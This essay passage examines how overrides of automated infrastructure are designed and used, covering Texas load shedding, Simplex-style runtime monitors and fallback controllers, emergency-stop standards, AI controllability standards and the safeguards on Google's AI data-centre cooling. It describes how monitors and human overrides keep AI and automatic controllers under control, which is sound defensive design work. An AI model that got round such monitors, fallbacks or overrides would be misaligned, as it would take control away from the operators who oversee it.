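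ERCOT's staff ordered another 3,000 MW of cuts at 1:50 and 3,500 MW at 1:55. Frequency rose back above 59.4 Hz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds, with 4 minutes and 37 seconds left on the timer. Unlike the Spanish operators, ERCOT's staff had already noticed the problem, because reserves had been running low since the previous evening, and they could fix it with a single instruction that the utilities had to follow at once. Even so, frequency fell to 59.304 Hz, almost exactly the point at which automatic load shedding begins, and relays cut off about 276 MW.

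No customer could have taken part in those minutes. But by seven that evening ERCOT had ordered 20,000 MW of load shedding, and it did not tell the utilities to restore all the remaining load until late on 17 February. The question of who should stay without power therefore lasted for days, even though the decision to cut it had to be made in minutes.

The utilities had meant to rotate the outages so that nobody was off for long. Their plans assumed much smaller cuts, and the arithmetic worked against them. If s is the share of load they must cut and c the share on circuits with critical loads, and another 25 per cent stays in reserve for automatic shedding, then perfect rotation leaves each remaining circuit without power for this fraction of the time:

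s ÷ (1 − 0.25 − c)

On 15 and 16 February, ERCOT ordered utilities to cut between 14 and 28 per cent of load. If circuits protected as critical carried 20 per cent of load (an illustrative figure), a household on an unprotected circuit would lose power for about six hours a day at the lower level of cuts and twelve at the higher. If they carried 40 per cent, the higher level would mean 19 hours. Protecting another circuit keeps the unprotected ones off for longer. Because utilities switch whole circuits, protecting a hospital also keeps the heating on in houses that share its circuit.

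In practice, rotation failed. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days, although storm damage to lines caused some of the outages. According to FERC and NERC, at least 210 people died, most of them from outage-related causes such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

There was time during those days to correct the choice of circuits. In the neighbouring grid run by the Southwest Power Pool, two companies contacted gas operators during the emergency and either kept their sites connected or checked that the sites had their own generators. The Texan plaintiffs alleged that at least one utility lengthened its list of critical facilities almost fivefold within a few days of the storm's start. If that is true, the list could have been much better before the storm, and it could be changed during one. When a household has been cold for a day, there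 is more than enough time to correct the outage while it continues, but the household's complaint can work only if someone at the utility has the authority to move its circuit up the queue.

### Inquiries afterwards

A review after the event can take as long as it needs, provided that somebody kept the records. FERC and NERC could reconstruct the night of 15 February minute by minute because ERCOT's systems had logged frequency, reserves and orders. The Iberian panel had more trouble gathering data. It has recommended a permanent record-sharing arrangement, so that legal negotiations do not delay the next inquiry, and joint drills to ensure companies can deliver standardised data within 24 hours of a major event.

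According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel first met two weeks after the blackout, published a factual report in October 2025 and finished in March 2026. Its 49 members included staff of the Spanish and Portuguese grid operators, but experts from Austria and Hungary, whose grids were unaffected, led it. That gives it some of the neutrality that Sarra asks of anyone who decides a contest. However, all the members came from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators. The report is also expressly not a finding of liability, and the panel's recommendations are voluntary.

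In Texas, the review led to Senate Bill 3, which took effect in June 2021. The law requires a yearly map of the electricity supply chain, new rules on which gas facilities count as critical, and at least one load-shedding drill each summer and winter. The state's Public Utility Commission must examine whether companies followed their load-shedding plans. Utilities must also tell customers how load shedding works and how to apply for protected status, which makes it easier to contest the settings before the next storm.

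An inquiry helps only if people act on it in time. The 2021 storm was the fourth cold-weather event in ten years to endanger the American grid's reliability, and FERC and NERC had issued recommendations after earlier events. The Iberian panel also found root causes very similar to those of a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe.

### Courts afterwards

Compensation has been much harder to get. Texas courts combined 31,600 storm-related cases into one proceeding, according to The Texas Lawbook. The plaintiffs sued nearly everyone in the chain, and different defendants avoided liability for different reasons.

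In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court held that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which shields government bodies from most civil suits, because it "provides an essential governmental service". ERCOT had ordered the cuts but therefore did not have to defend them in court. In March 2026 a bankruptcy judge also applied the immunity to a gross negligence claim on behalf of a company, the power retailer Entrust Energy, as Bloomberg Law's *Texas Grid Operator Immune From Entrust Gross Negligence Suit* (2026) reports.

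A state appeals court decided that wholesale generators have no legal duty to retail customers to keep electricity flowing. The court's chief justice said that a new duty would upend the framework the legislature had built, according to the Texas Lawbook. In a brief quoted by Texas Scorecard, the plaintiffs replied that the decision would free generators from all liability for harm to Texans. On 27 March 2026 the Texas Supreme Court let the result stand without giving reasons, and four of its nine justices took no part. The Texas Tribune (2026), which reported the decision, puts the death toll at more than 240, which is higher than the figure from FERC and NERC.

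The case against the utilities is the most relevant to load shedding because they chose which circuits to cut. Another appeals court dismissed the claims of ordinary negligence but allowed those of gross negligence and intentional nuisance, as The Texas Lawbook explains. In June 2025 the Supreme Court permanently dismissed the nuisance claims because, the court held, the utilities had not created the cold. It also found the gross negligence claims insufficient as written, but let the plaintiffs plead them again.

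Gross negligence requires an extreme risk that the defendant knew about and met with "conscious indifference". The court applied this test separately to the fast decisions and the slow ones. ERCOT had ordered the utilities to cut power without delay, and nothing in the pleadings suggested that they were doing less than their best in those moments. The court left open whether they had been grossly negligent in planning for the storm, or in the hours and days after the first cuts.

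It also required the plaintiffs to allege that the utilities could have reduced the deaths and injuries while still obeying ERCOT's rules, and chose not to. If the rules plausibly required what a utility did, the court presumes that it was not indifferent. This seems fair to a company that faces penalties for disobeying. But the condition is demanding, because to describe a lawful alternative in any detail, a plaintiff would want to know which other circuits the utility could have cut that night, and the utility holds most of that information. The ruling also makes it more important to challenge bad rules before a storm, since a utility may later be able to use an unchallenged rule as its defence.

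### Design or override

If live correction is often impossible and compensation is uncertain, one response is to put all the effort into getting the design right. Santoro, a professor of management, argues for this in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t?*, which discusses AI used by governments and non-profits. He says late human intervention is often too slow and too inconsistent, especially in a crisis, so officials should settle the trade-offs before they switch the system on. He also argues that if the cues that guide a human responder are systematic enough to rely on, designers can build them into the system. When something fails, he would ask why nobody anticipated it in the design. His examples, from policing and counter-terrorism, are hypothetical, and he offers no data on how often overrides fail.

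The Iberian blackout supports his view. A voltage above a known limit is a highly systematic cue. Faster staff could hardly have prevented the cascade, but the panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have.

The objection is that the people who design the settings cannot foresee every case. The defence plans in Spain and Portugal worked as designed and still failed, because their designers had planned for a different emergency. Santoro could answer that both disasters were more foreseeable than they looked, because Europe had had a similar incident a year earlier and ERCOT had considered extreme weather that winter. That is a good answer for these two cases, though it is much easier to give afterwards, and it doesn't help people during an emergency that the designers did miss.

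Santoro accepts part of this, since he wants managers to keep monitoring results and catch unintended consequences early. But he seems too confident when he writes that errors in routine functions such as traffic management are visible and often reversible. SDOT's managers had no figures for pedestrian delay on Mercer Street and would have missed the problem there unless somebody complained.

His argument is strongest for the first seconds of an event, when there is only time for the system to respond as designed. It is weaker for the hours that follow, when operators can still learn that a gas plant or a sick person has lost power and respond. Good design can also give people more time to step in. Somebody had set the nine-minute timer on Texan generators years before the storm. With a four-minute timer, the generators would have disconnected 23 seconds before ERCOT's staff got the frequency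 back up.

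## How is an override built so that using it is safe?

An engineer who overrides a controller needs another way to manage the water, trains or traffic, because they keep moving. Unless that alternative is prepared in advance, the override may replace one danger with another. The orders to shed load in Texas took effect within minutes because the utilities already had plans for cutting circuits.

### Why switching off can be dangerous

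Suppose a tank supplies a small town with water. Its level must stay between 1 metre, below which the outlet draws in air, and 5 metres, above which the tank overflows. A controller opens and closes the inlet valve so that the tank fills when electricity for pumping is cheap. With the valve fully open and nobody using water, the level rises by 4 centimetres a minute. (All these numbers are invented.)

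An engineer who distrusts the controller cuts its power when the level is 4.5 metres. The valve stays open, and the tank overflows twelve and a half minutes later. A valve that springs shut when it loses power would prevent the overflow, but peak demand would then lower the level by 3 centimetres a minute, and the tank would reach its lower limit in just under two hours.

Even a safe stop can be disruptive. On 9 August 2019, a power disturbance in Britain triggered an oil refinery's internal safety systems. The refinery shut down safely but took several weeks to resume full operations, according to the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020). On a railway, the usual fallback is to stop the trains. When a digital radio system failed in Germany on 23 June 2026, trains across the country stopped running for about two hours, according to Rzeczpospolita's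 *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026). The operator held them at stations, which are much better places to wait than open track.

A fallback state has to keep the service within safe limits without the controller for as long as the repair takes. The system must be able to reach it from any condition. The fallback can't depend on the part that has failed, and it has to start on demand, which nobody can be sure of without testing. In the British disturbance, all four affected hospitals switched automatically to backup power, but one water company's booster pumps failed to switch, and 3,000 customers had low pressure. At one airport the backup supply worked within minutes, but a fault in the site's own network disrupted services such as check-in for about 50 minutes.

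Choosing a fallback also means choosing an objective. If the adaptive controller at the junction outside the old people's home failed, a fixed timing plan from years ago would keep cars from colliding but might give residents too little time to cross. Residents therefore have as much reason to ask about the fallback plan as about the controller.

### Handing over control, step by step

Suppose the engineer at the tank now has a proper manual mode. A transfer from automatic to manual could go like this:

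1. **Freeze or match the outputs.** The valve is 60 per cent open. Either it holds that position for a moment, or the manual control takes on the same value before it is live.
2. **Check the limits.** The control system works out how long the frozen position is safe. If the tank would overflow before the engineer could act, the system goes straight to its fallback state.
3. **Hand over.** The controller loses the ability to move the valve, and the manual control gains it. Only one of them may command the valve at a time.
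4. **Confirm.** The screen shows who is in control and where the valve really is, as measured by a sensor on the valve. The engineer acknowledges this.
5. **Log.** The system records the time, the person, the level, the valve position and the reason.
6. **Return.** When the level is well within its limits and somebody has dealt with the cause, the engineer goes through the steps in reverse.

Matching matters because the manual control may still hold an old value. If the valve is 60 per cent open and the last person left the manual control at 20 per cent, an unmatched transfer closes the valve by 40 points at once. In a long pipe, such a sudden closure causes a pressure surge that can burst the pipe.

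A similar jump can occur on the way back. Many controllers add up their past error, which is the gap between the level they aim for and the level they measure, and open the valve further as the sum grows. Suppose the target is 4.0 metres and the engineer deliberately holds the tank at 3.7 metres for an hour. If the controller keeps adding in the background, at one percentage point of valve opening for each metre-minute of error, its output grows by

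0.3 m × 60 min × 1 = 18 percentage points,

although nothing was wrong. The valve would jump by that much on its return to automatic. Control engineers call this windup, and they prevent it by making the idle controller keep its sum consistent with the valve's actual position.

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, give similar conditions for changing modes well. The system should give clear notice of the change, always show its current mode, and switch without becoming unstable or doing anything unintended. Displays should also explain the system's goal in each mode and what will make it leave that mode. Otherwise the engineer may not realise that the same button now does something else.

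Their example of a failed handover is the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots struggled to take control. Two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The third step from the tank example never happened, because the pilots and the automation both kept commanding the same equipment. Jalaeian and colleagues drew their fourteen heuristics from a review of 120 articles and revised them after feedback from two groups of practitioners, 21 people in all. They acknowledge that the heuristics still need testing in practice. Even with an interface that meets all of them, an operator would need the skill to run the tank by hand.

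### The Simplex design

In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed a way to automate the decision to hand over control. In their Simplex design, a complex controller runs the system most of the time because it performs better. A simple, thoroughly tested controller serves as the backup, and a monitor selects which of the two is in control. Engineers don't have to prove that the complex controller is always right, as long as the monitor and the simple controller are always right. Simplex is an example of runtime assurance, the broader term for designs that check a system's safety while it operates.

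The monitor needs a rule for when to switch. S is the set of safe states, which for the tank means every level from 1 to 5 metres. The recoverable set, R, contains the states in S where the simple controller could take over immediately and keep the system in S from then on, under every disturbance the designers have allowed for. R is smaller than S. For example, a tank at 4.99 metres with its inlet wide open is still safe, but no controller could close the valve before the level passed 5 metres. The monitor must therefore switch while the system is still in R, allowing for whatever the complex controller might do before the next check.

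At the tank, the simple controller closes the inlet when the level is high and opens it when the level is low. The valve takes ten minutes to move, and a cautious designer assumes that it has no effect until it has finished. The monitor checks the level every five minutes. The highest level at which it can leave the complex controller in command is

h = 5.00 − r(τ + Δ) = 5.00 − 0.04 × (10 + 5) = 4.40 m,

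where r is the fastest possible rise in metres a minute, τ the time the valve takes and Δ the time between checks. The lowest level follows in the same way from the fastest possible fall, 1.00 + 0.03 × 15 = 1.45 metres.

| Set of levels | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.00 m | 5.00 m |
| Recoverable by the simple controller | 1.30 m | 4.60 m |
| Complex controller may stay in command | 1.45 m | 4.40 m |

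In the worst case, the monitor checks the tank when the water is just under 4.40 metres and leaves the complex controller running. Five minutes later the level is almost 4.60 metres, and the simple controller takes over. The valve finishes closing ten minutes after that, with the water just below the rim.

The safety limits leave the complex controller 2.95 of the tank's 4 metres to take advantage of cheap electricity. If the monitor checked every minute instead of every five, this band would widen to 3.23 metres without any loss of safety. The monitor also needs a gap between the level at which it takes control away and the level at which it gives it back. For example, it could wait until the water level is between 2 and 4 metres before giving control back. With a single threshold, control could switch back and forth every few minutes.

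The calculation can also show that no adequate fallback exists. Suppose the supply pipe can raise the level by only 2 centimetres a minute, while the town's peak demand lowers it by 3. Even with the inlet fully open, the level falls by 1 centimetre a minute. If peak demand could last indefinitely, the simple controller could not guarantee recovery from any level. The town would need a second source of water or an agreed way of reducing demand.

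This works only if the designers' assumptions hold. A burst main could drain the tank faster than 3 centimetres a minute, and a stuck level sensor would give the monitor and both controllers the same wrong reading. Separate sensors help with the second problem, but an event outside the designers' assumptions can still make the whole arrangement fail, as happened in Spain and Portugal. Real systems also have many more variables than a tank, which makes R much harder to calculate, so designers often use a smaller set that they can prove is recoverable and accept more unnecessary takeovers.

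### What the standards ask for

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. In category 0, the machine loses power immediately. In category 1, it comes to a controlled stop with the power on and then loses power. In category 2, it comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power. An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, depending on the risks. For a large water pump, category 1 would often be better, because slowing the motor gradually avoids a pressure surge.

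ISO 13850 covers the emergency stop function. A single human action must be enough to trigger it. It has to be available at all times and take priority over every other function in every operating mode. The stop stays in force until a person resets it by hand, and the reset alone must not restart the machine. The standard also treats the emergency stop as an addition to guards and other protection, so a manufacturer can't use it as a substitute for guarding a blade.

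A person pressing an emergency stop shouldn't first have to work out what it will do. That principle works for a lathe, which is harmless when it stands still, but stopping a power grid or a hospital's ventilation is itself harmful. For infrastructure, the nearest equivalent is a button that puts the system into a tested fallback state, so that designers work out the consequences before anyone has to act quickly.

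The more recent ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) covers the controllability of AI systems, which is the ability of a person or another outside agent to intervene in how the system works. Sharma and Pursiainen list its main concerns as observability, transfer of control, reaction to uncertainty and verification of controllability. At the tank, observability means that the engineer can see the level, the valve position and the current mode. The transfer of control is the six-step procedure. Uncertainty arises if the valve sensor stops reporting halfway through the handover, and the designers must decide in advance what happens then. Verification means testing all this, preferably with an engineer who is busy with something else when the alarm sounds.

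Sharma and Pursiainen also point to ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report that discusses placing safety functions that use no AI around AI-controlled equipment. The simple controller and the monitor in the Simplex design could both be such safety functions. Sharma and Pursiainen conclude from the two documents that more autonomy is acceptable in critical infrastructure only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time.

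### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2018 Google put an AI system from DeepMind, its AI company, in direct control of the cooling in several data centres. An earlier version only made recommendations, which data-centre managers could accept or ignore, and it saved around 40 per cent of the energy used for cooling (MIT Technology Review, *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*, 2018). In terms of the four oversight modes, the change moved Google's staff from in the loop to on the loop. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators prompted the change by saying that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

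Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use, and the system picks the combination predicted to use the least energy while meeting a set of safety constraints. It then sends those actions from the cloud to the data centre, where a local control system checks them before carrying them out. Gamble and Gao describe eight safeguards, which fall roughly into three groups.

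| When it applies | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Before an action | The AI discards actions in which it has low confidence |
| | Two checks: one against constraints the operators have defined, one by the local control system against its own |
| While the system runs | Continuous monitoring for breaches of the safety constraints |
| | Constant communication between the cloud and the data centre |
| When something goes wrong | Automatic move to a neutral state after a breach |
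| | Smooth transfer, to avoid sudden changes |
| | Conventional rules and heuristics as a backup |
| | A human override that takes precedence over any AI action |

The last group contains most of what a safe override needs. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the on-site rules that the industry already used would take over the cooling. The local check is also valuable because it runs in the building and still works if the cloud service sends a bad instruction. The arrangement resembles the Simplex design, in which simple rules back up a complex controller, although Gamble and Gao don't describe calculating the recoverable set.

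As a safeguard, Google also accepted smaller energy savings by confining the AI to a narrower operating range than it might have used, as in the tank. The improvement over cooling before the AI took control was 12 per cent at launch and about 30 per cent nine months later. Both figures come from the companies that built and ran the system. Gamble and Gao give no figures for how often operators took over or how often the system reverted to its neutral state, so their article is better evidence of how the override was designed than of how well it worked.

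### Trains that their drivers could not restart

The British disturbance of August 2019 began at 4:52 p.m. with a lightning strike on a transmission line. The grid lost at least 2,000 MW of generation, about twice the reserve its operator held. Frequency, normally 50 Hz, fell to 48.8 Hz, at which point automatic load shedding cut off more than a million customers. The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee reports that frequency returned to normal within five minutes and every customer had power again within 45 minutes.

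The railway took much longer to recover, even though nearly all of its power supply had stayed on. Two fleets of Siemens trains, which Govia Thameslink Railway (GTR) ran in and around London, shut down within a fifth of a second of the frequency dropping below 49 Hz. According to the Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020), the software locked out 29 trains. When drivers failed to restart them, they received instructions by radio to reset the battery, which worked on seven trains. The other 22 needed a technician on board with a laptop, and there were too few technicians to reach them all at once. GTR's own count was higher, according to RAIL's *Software prevented GTR Desiro City's from being reset during National Grid power*, with 60 units shut down and 27 recovered without a technician. An interim government report quoted by Resilience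 First (2019) also put the total at 60 trains, with about half restarted by their drivers.

On trains with the older software, a driver could clear any lock-out by resetting the battery. Siemens had realised that this was dangerous, because a driver who did not know what had caused a lock-out might restore power to a damaged component and start a fire or electrocute somebody. In the newer software, Siemens therefore blocked the driver's reset for a list of serious conditions, including low supply frequency.

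The train did not need a permanent lock-out. The Office of Rail and Road understood that the low-frequency shutdown was meant to stop the train's power converter from interfering with signalling circuits. That danger ends when the frequency recovers, so the train could have restarted by itself. Siemens wrote that the original design stopped the converter below 49 Hz and restarted it automatically above 49.5 Hz, with a gap between the two thresholds like the one at the tank. It accepted that a temporary fall in frequency should not have caused a permanent lock-out.

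The designers had also considered faults one train at a time. Most faults on the list, such as a damaged component, affect a single train, which a technician can deal with. A fall in frequency affects every train on the network at once, and all trains with the same software respond in the same way. Network Rail recorded 371 cancelled trains, 220 partly cancelled and 14,428 minutes of delay. The regulator found no breach of the rules that would justify enforcement. Siemens agreed to change the software, and the regulator asked for a check of every other condition that led to a permanent lock-out.

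Jalaeian and colleagues argue that people are responsible for what an automated system does and must therefore be able to take full control of it. Applied strictly, their rule would have kept the driver's reset, along with its risk of fire. Siemens had a sound reason to remove the reset, but removed it in more cases than that reason covered. A better solution would have been to tell the driver why the train had stopped. If the screen had shown that the supply frequency had dropped and was now normal, the driver could have reset the train without guessing at the cause, and the software could still have blocked resets after a real electrical fault.

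Passengers could claim refunds, starting at half the single fare for a delay of 30 minutes. Claims rose to their highest level in more than a year, but complaints did not rise, which the regulator took as a sign that the process worked. An investigation found the mistake in the lock-out list, which compensation would not have revealed.

### Streetlights that San Diego could not separate from their cameras

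San Diego's "smart" streetlights apparently never had the means of correction the city needed, whereas the trains had one that Siemens had taken away from the driver. In 2016 officials said the lights would save energy, because the city could dim them remotely, and would also count traffic and measure air quality. The lights also carried cameras, which the police came to use. After the council refused to fund the programme in 2020, the mayor ordered staff to cut off access to the network.

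Voice of San Diego, relying on the city's emails, reports that the cameras and streetlights shared a power supply, so cutting power to the cameras would have darkened hundreds of lights. There was also no software switch to turn the cameras off. The chief executive of Ubicquia, which owned the technology, offered to write one but reminded officials that the city had no agreement with his company. "The units were not designed for this originally," he wrote. Instead, AT&T deactivated the data connection, and Ubicquia removed the city's credentials. The cameras kept recording, and each device stored its footage for five days. When the city asked for that period to be cut to zero, the chief executive said he would help once the city had paid for the previous year.

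The city had the authority to stop the cameras but could not easily shut them off on their own. Installing a separate circuit or a software switch at the start would have cost little compared with visiting hundreds of poles later. A buyer can find this kind of problem by asking, for each function of a system, how to stop it alone. The question of who controls the cameras came up again in August 2023, when the council let the police use cameras and number-plate readers on 500 streetlights despite objections from many of the same activists, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023).

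A supplier may be able to stop a system as well as correct it. Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* describes an allegation about trains that would not run after a competitor of their manufacturer had serviced them. The competitor hired hackers to study the software, and their findings suggested that the manufacturer might have programmed the trains to fail in certain conditions, such as standing for more than ten days at a rival's repair yard. This remains an allegation, and Poland's state audit office, where Zubrzycka-Wasil works, has not investigated it. A buyer who could inspect the software would at least know what can stop the trains.

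### False stop signals on Polish railways

Anyone who gains access to an override can misuse it. Polish trains have an emergency radio system that lets railway staff stop them remotely. In August 2023, unauthorized people repeatedly sent the stop signal. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reports that nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed over one weekend. The following Tuesday, another 25 trains stopped in four regions, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023). Police arrested two men over the signals, one of them a serving police officer.

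Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* quotes an expert who says that the network's operator records several hundred cases of this misuse a year, and that they were long treated as hooliganism. The operator said that passengers had not been in danger, because the system is separate from traffic control. The signal can brake a train but can't change a track signal or a route, so the attacks caused only delays.

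Requiring authentication, so that a train obeys only a signal from an approved sender, would stop most of this misuse. It would also create a new way for a genuine emergency signal to fail, for instance because a code has expired or a frightened member of staff enters it wrongly. Suppose there are N false signals a year, each costing c, and M genuine emergencies. If authentication blocks every false signal but also blocks a fraction q of the genuine ones, each at a cost of C, it reduces the total cost only if

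N × c > M × q × C.

As an illustration, if there are 300 false signals and ten genuine emergencies, and authentication fails one per cent of the time, it is worth having as long as one missed emergency does less harm than 3,000 false stops. Delaying a few trains may well do less than a three-thousandth of the harm of a collision, in which case the open channel is better. If better equipment cuts the failure rate to one in ten thousand, the threshold rises to 300,000 false stops and authentication is much more attractive. The time spent on authentication also leaves less time to prevent the harm.

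Designers can reduce the trade-off by requiring stronger authorization for some actions than for others. Where stopping is harmless, the stop can be easy to trigger, while restarting the system or changing its settings requires a login and perhaps a second person. Emergency stops under ISO 13850 already separate stopping from restarting, though for safety rather than security.

This works less well for infrastructure that must keep running. Anyone who could open every circuit breaker in a city with one unauthenticated command could cause a blackout, so an unauthenticated channel there should only start a tested fallback state, one district at a time where possible. At the tank, a wall button could hand control to the simple controller without a password. If an intruder pressed it, the town would lose its cheap electricity for the night, but the tank's level would stay between 1 and 5 metres.

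## Do people make things better when they override automation?

Even a well-built override depends on the judgement of the person using it. ERCOT's staff probably saved the Texas grid in February 2021 by ordering power cuts within minutes. In other emergencies, people have reduced the output of equipment that was working correctly.

### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island 2 nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened correctly when the pressure rose but then failed to close. The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours.

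During the accident at Three Mile Island, an emergency system automatically pumped fresh water into the reactor. The operators then cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, according to *The Need For Change* (1979), the report of the presidential commission on the accident. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods, which severely damaged the fuel. The commission found that if the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with a valve stuck open.

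The operators had learned in training to keep the water in the pressurizer at a specified level, and they were afraid the system was filling up completely. That level is normally a good guide to how much water the reactor has. But as the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed the pressurizer level up while the reactor was losing water. The operators also believed the valve was shut because of a light on the control panel, which showed only that the signal to close it had been sent.

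The operators were therefore relying on a measurement that no longer represented what they cared about. An adaptive traffic signal that counts cars but not pedestrians has a similar weakness. At Three Mile Island, however, people acted on the poor measurement, and the automatic system was right.

The President's Commission estimated the accident's cost at one to two billion dollars. Most of the radiation stayed inside the plant, and the commission was practically certain that the accident would cause fewer than ten additional cancer deaths, and possibly none. The main effect on health was severe but short-lived mental stress among people living nearby.

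### The Maeslant barrier

The Dutch put software in control of closing the Maeslant barrier, which protects about two million people in and around Rotterdam from storm surges. When the forecast water level at Rotterdam reaches three metres above the Dutch reference level, the software starts closing the barrier's two floating gates across the shipping channel without human approval.

CGI, the company that built the decision software, says that humans fail once in every 1,000 decisions and that the responsible ministry judged a computer to be safer. CGI calls the figure scientifically proven, but it has an interest in the comparison. A single rate for all human decisions is also hard to believe, because an engineer woken at night by a storm will surely make more mistakes than one reading a forecast on a quiet afternoon.

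*Failure Analysis of the Hydraulic Drive System in a Storm Surge Barrier* (2001) gives a required failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for the whole barrier system. If the person deciding on closure failed once in 1,000 times, this would use up the entire allowance and leave nothing for failures of the pumps, doors and motors. The engineers had to divide the allowance among so many parts that the hydraulic drive and control system had to fail less than once in a million operations.

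Dutch law now sets a looser standard of one failure in 100 requests to close, according to *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact* (Waasdorp, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. A person who fails once in 1,000 decisions would account for only a tenth of the failures allowed, so CGI's figure is a weaker argument for automation today than it was when the barrier opened in 1997.

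The software has its own faults. *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) describes three programs. One decides when to close the barrier, a second runs the pumps, valves and dock doors, and a third pushes the gates into the river. Beers and colleagues translated the specification of the second program, about 15,000 lines of code, into a mathematical model that a computer can check. They found that when some pumps malfunction, the program can run more pumps than the electricity supply allows. They also cite an earlier comparison that found discrepancies between one component of the decision program and its specification. Neither finding shows that the barrier would have stayed open in a storm. But Waasdorp reports that software contributes most to the barrier's estimated risk of failure, and that the analysts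 calculated its reliability with an outdated method.

Operators can still control the barrier by hand, and it would not meet its target without them. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs the barrier, keeps a fault tree, a diagram of how individual failures could combine to stop it from working. According to Walraven's 2019 presentation for the agency, *Maeslant Barrier*, the tree contains about 9,000 basic events and accounts for both human error and "human corrective capabilities". Waasdorp says that analysts account for these capabilities by finding the smallest combinations of failures that would prevent closure, then lowering the probability assigned to each one that the crew has a suitable procedure for handling.

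According to Waasdorp, nobody has properly verified how reliable those human interventions are. He examined this gap and two others, the ageing of components and events about which experts know very little. Depending on the assumptions, the three gaps could make the barrier's estimated probability of failure ten times higher or up to 50 per cent lower. Vrancken, Van den Berg and Dos Santos Soares had already concluded from the barrier's history, in *Human factors in system reliability* (2008), that people can't be excluded from operating such a system or from its decisions.

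### How rare mistaken overrides must be

People can rescue a system when its automation fails, but they can also interfere when it is working. Suppose the automation fails in a fraction p of emergencies, and people put right a fraction r of those failures. In a fraction q of the emergencies that the automation would have handled well, they override it and cause a failure themselves. The overall chance of failure is then

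p(1 − r) + (1 − p)q.

Without any human intervention it is simply p. People therefore improve the result only if

p × r > (1 − p) × q.

If people rescue half of all failures (an invented figure), this gives the following limits.

| How often the automation fails | Mistaken overrides must be rarer than |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 emergencies | 1 in 18 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 198 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,998 |

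The more reliable the automation is, the fewer mistakes people can make before their overrides do more harm than good. Three Mile Island belongs on the q side of the inequality, because the emergency cooling had worked. The American regulator had hardly considered q before the accident. Roger Mattson, a senior safety official there, told the President's Commission that the operator had been seen as "a force for good", which amounts to assuming that q is zero.

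Measures that prevent harmful overrides can also prevent helpful ones. The lock-outs that stopped drivers of Siemens trains from making dangerous resets also stopped them from restarting trains that had no fault in August 2019. It may be safer to ask for a second person's agreement before an operator turns off a protective system, if the emergency leaves enough time.

The formula treats every failure as equally bad, which is rarely true. Closing a flood barrier unnecessarily delays ships for some hours, whereas failing to close it in a storm could flood a city. An operator who is unsure whether to close the barrier should therefore lean towards closing it, even if she will often close it unnecessarily.

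### What the known cases can't prove

The Texan operators had hours of warning, knew which action would help and could see it working. The operators at Three Mile Island had none of these advantages. No instrument directly showed that the cooling water was turning into steam, and the action they chose made the displayed water level look better while the reactor's condition got worse.

A similar valve had stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. There too, according to the President's Commission, operators wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling. But after about 20 minutes somebody stopped the leak by closing a second valve on the same line, and the incident had no serious consequences. The reactor was also running at only nine per cent of full power. The incident could therefore count as a bad override, a good one or luck.

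Cases like these can show how an override helps or harms, but not which happens more often. Governments order inquiries after disasters, so if operators made 1,000 overrides in a year, of which 990 helped and ten caused accidents, nearly all the official reports would concern the ten. A company's own publicity may have the opposite bias and describe the rescues, so neither source provides p, r or q.

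Successful overrides are also hard to judge because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. At Three Mile Island, investigators could work out that full cooling would have protected the core. But when an engineer cancels a controller's plan and nothing goes wrong, the plan may have been fine too. Operators could get better evidence by logging every override, including seemingly trivial ones, and later simulating the controller's original plan. They should do the same for a sample of cases where someone considered intervening but didn't, or the record will miss the errors that people let through.

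### Why trained people miss errors

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers install a controller because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to check that it works well. The operator can't repeat the controller's calculations as it runs, so can only judge whether the results look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote, in a passage quoted in the European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Designers also leave the operator whatever tasks they could not automate, which are often the hardest.

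#### Loss of practice

Operators who rarely control a system by hand gradually lose the skill, but they still need it when something unusual happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. Operators of the Maeslant barrier face this problem because it rarely closes in a real storm. Walraven notes that the necessary expertise is scarce and that people can often gain it only by taking part in operations.

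A control room that automates today still employs people who used to do the work by hand, and they may take over from the automation very well. Their successors will have learned the job by watching the automation, and may take over less well. A utility that measures how well its staff take over in the first few years could therefore be too optimistic about the next twenty.

#### Automation bias

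People also tend to accept an automated recommendation without looking for evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias. EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

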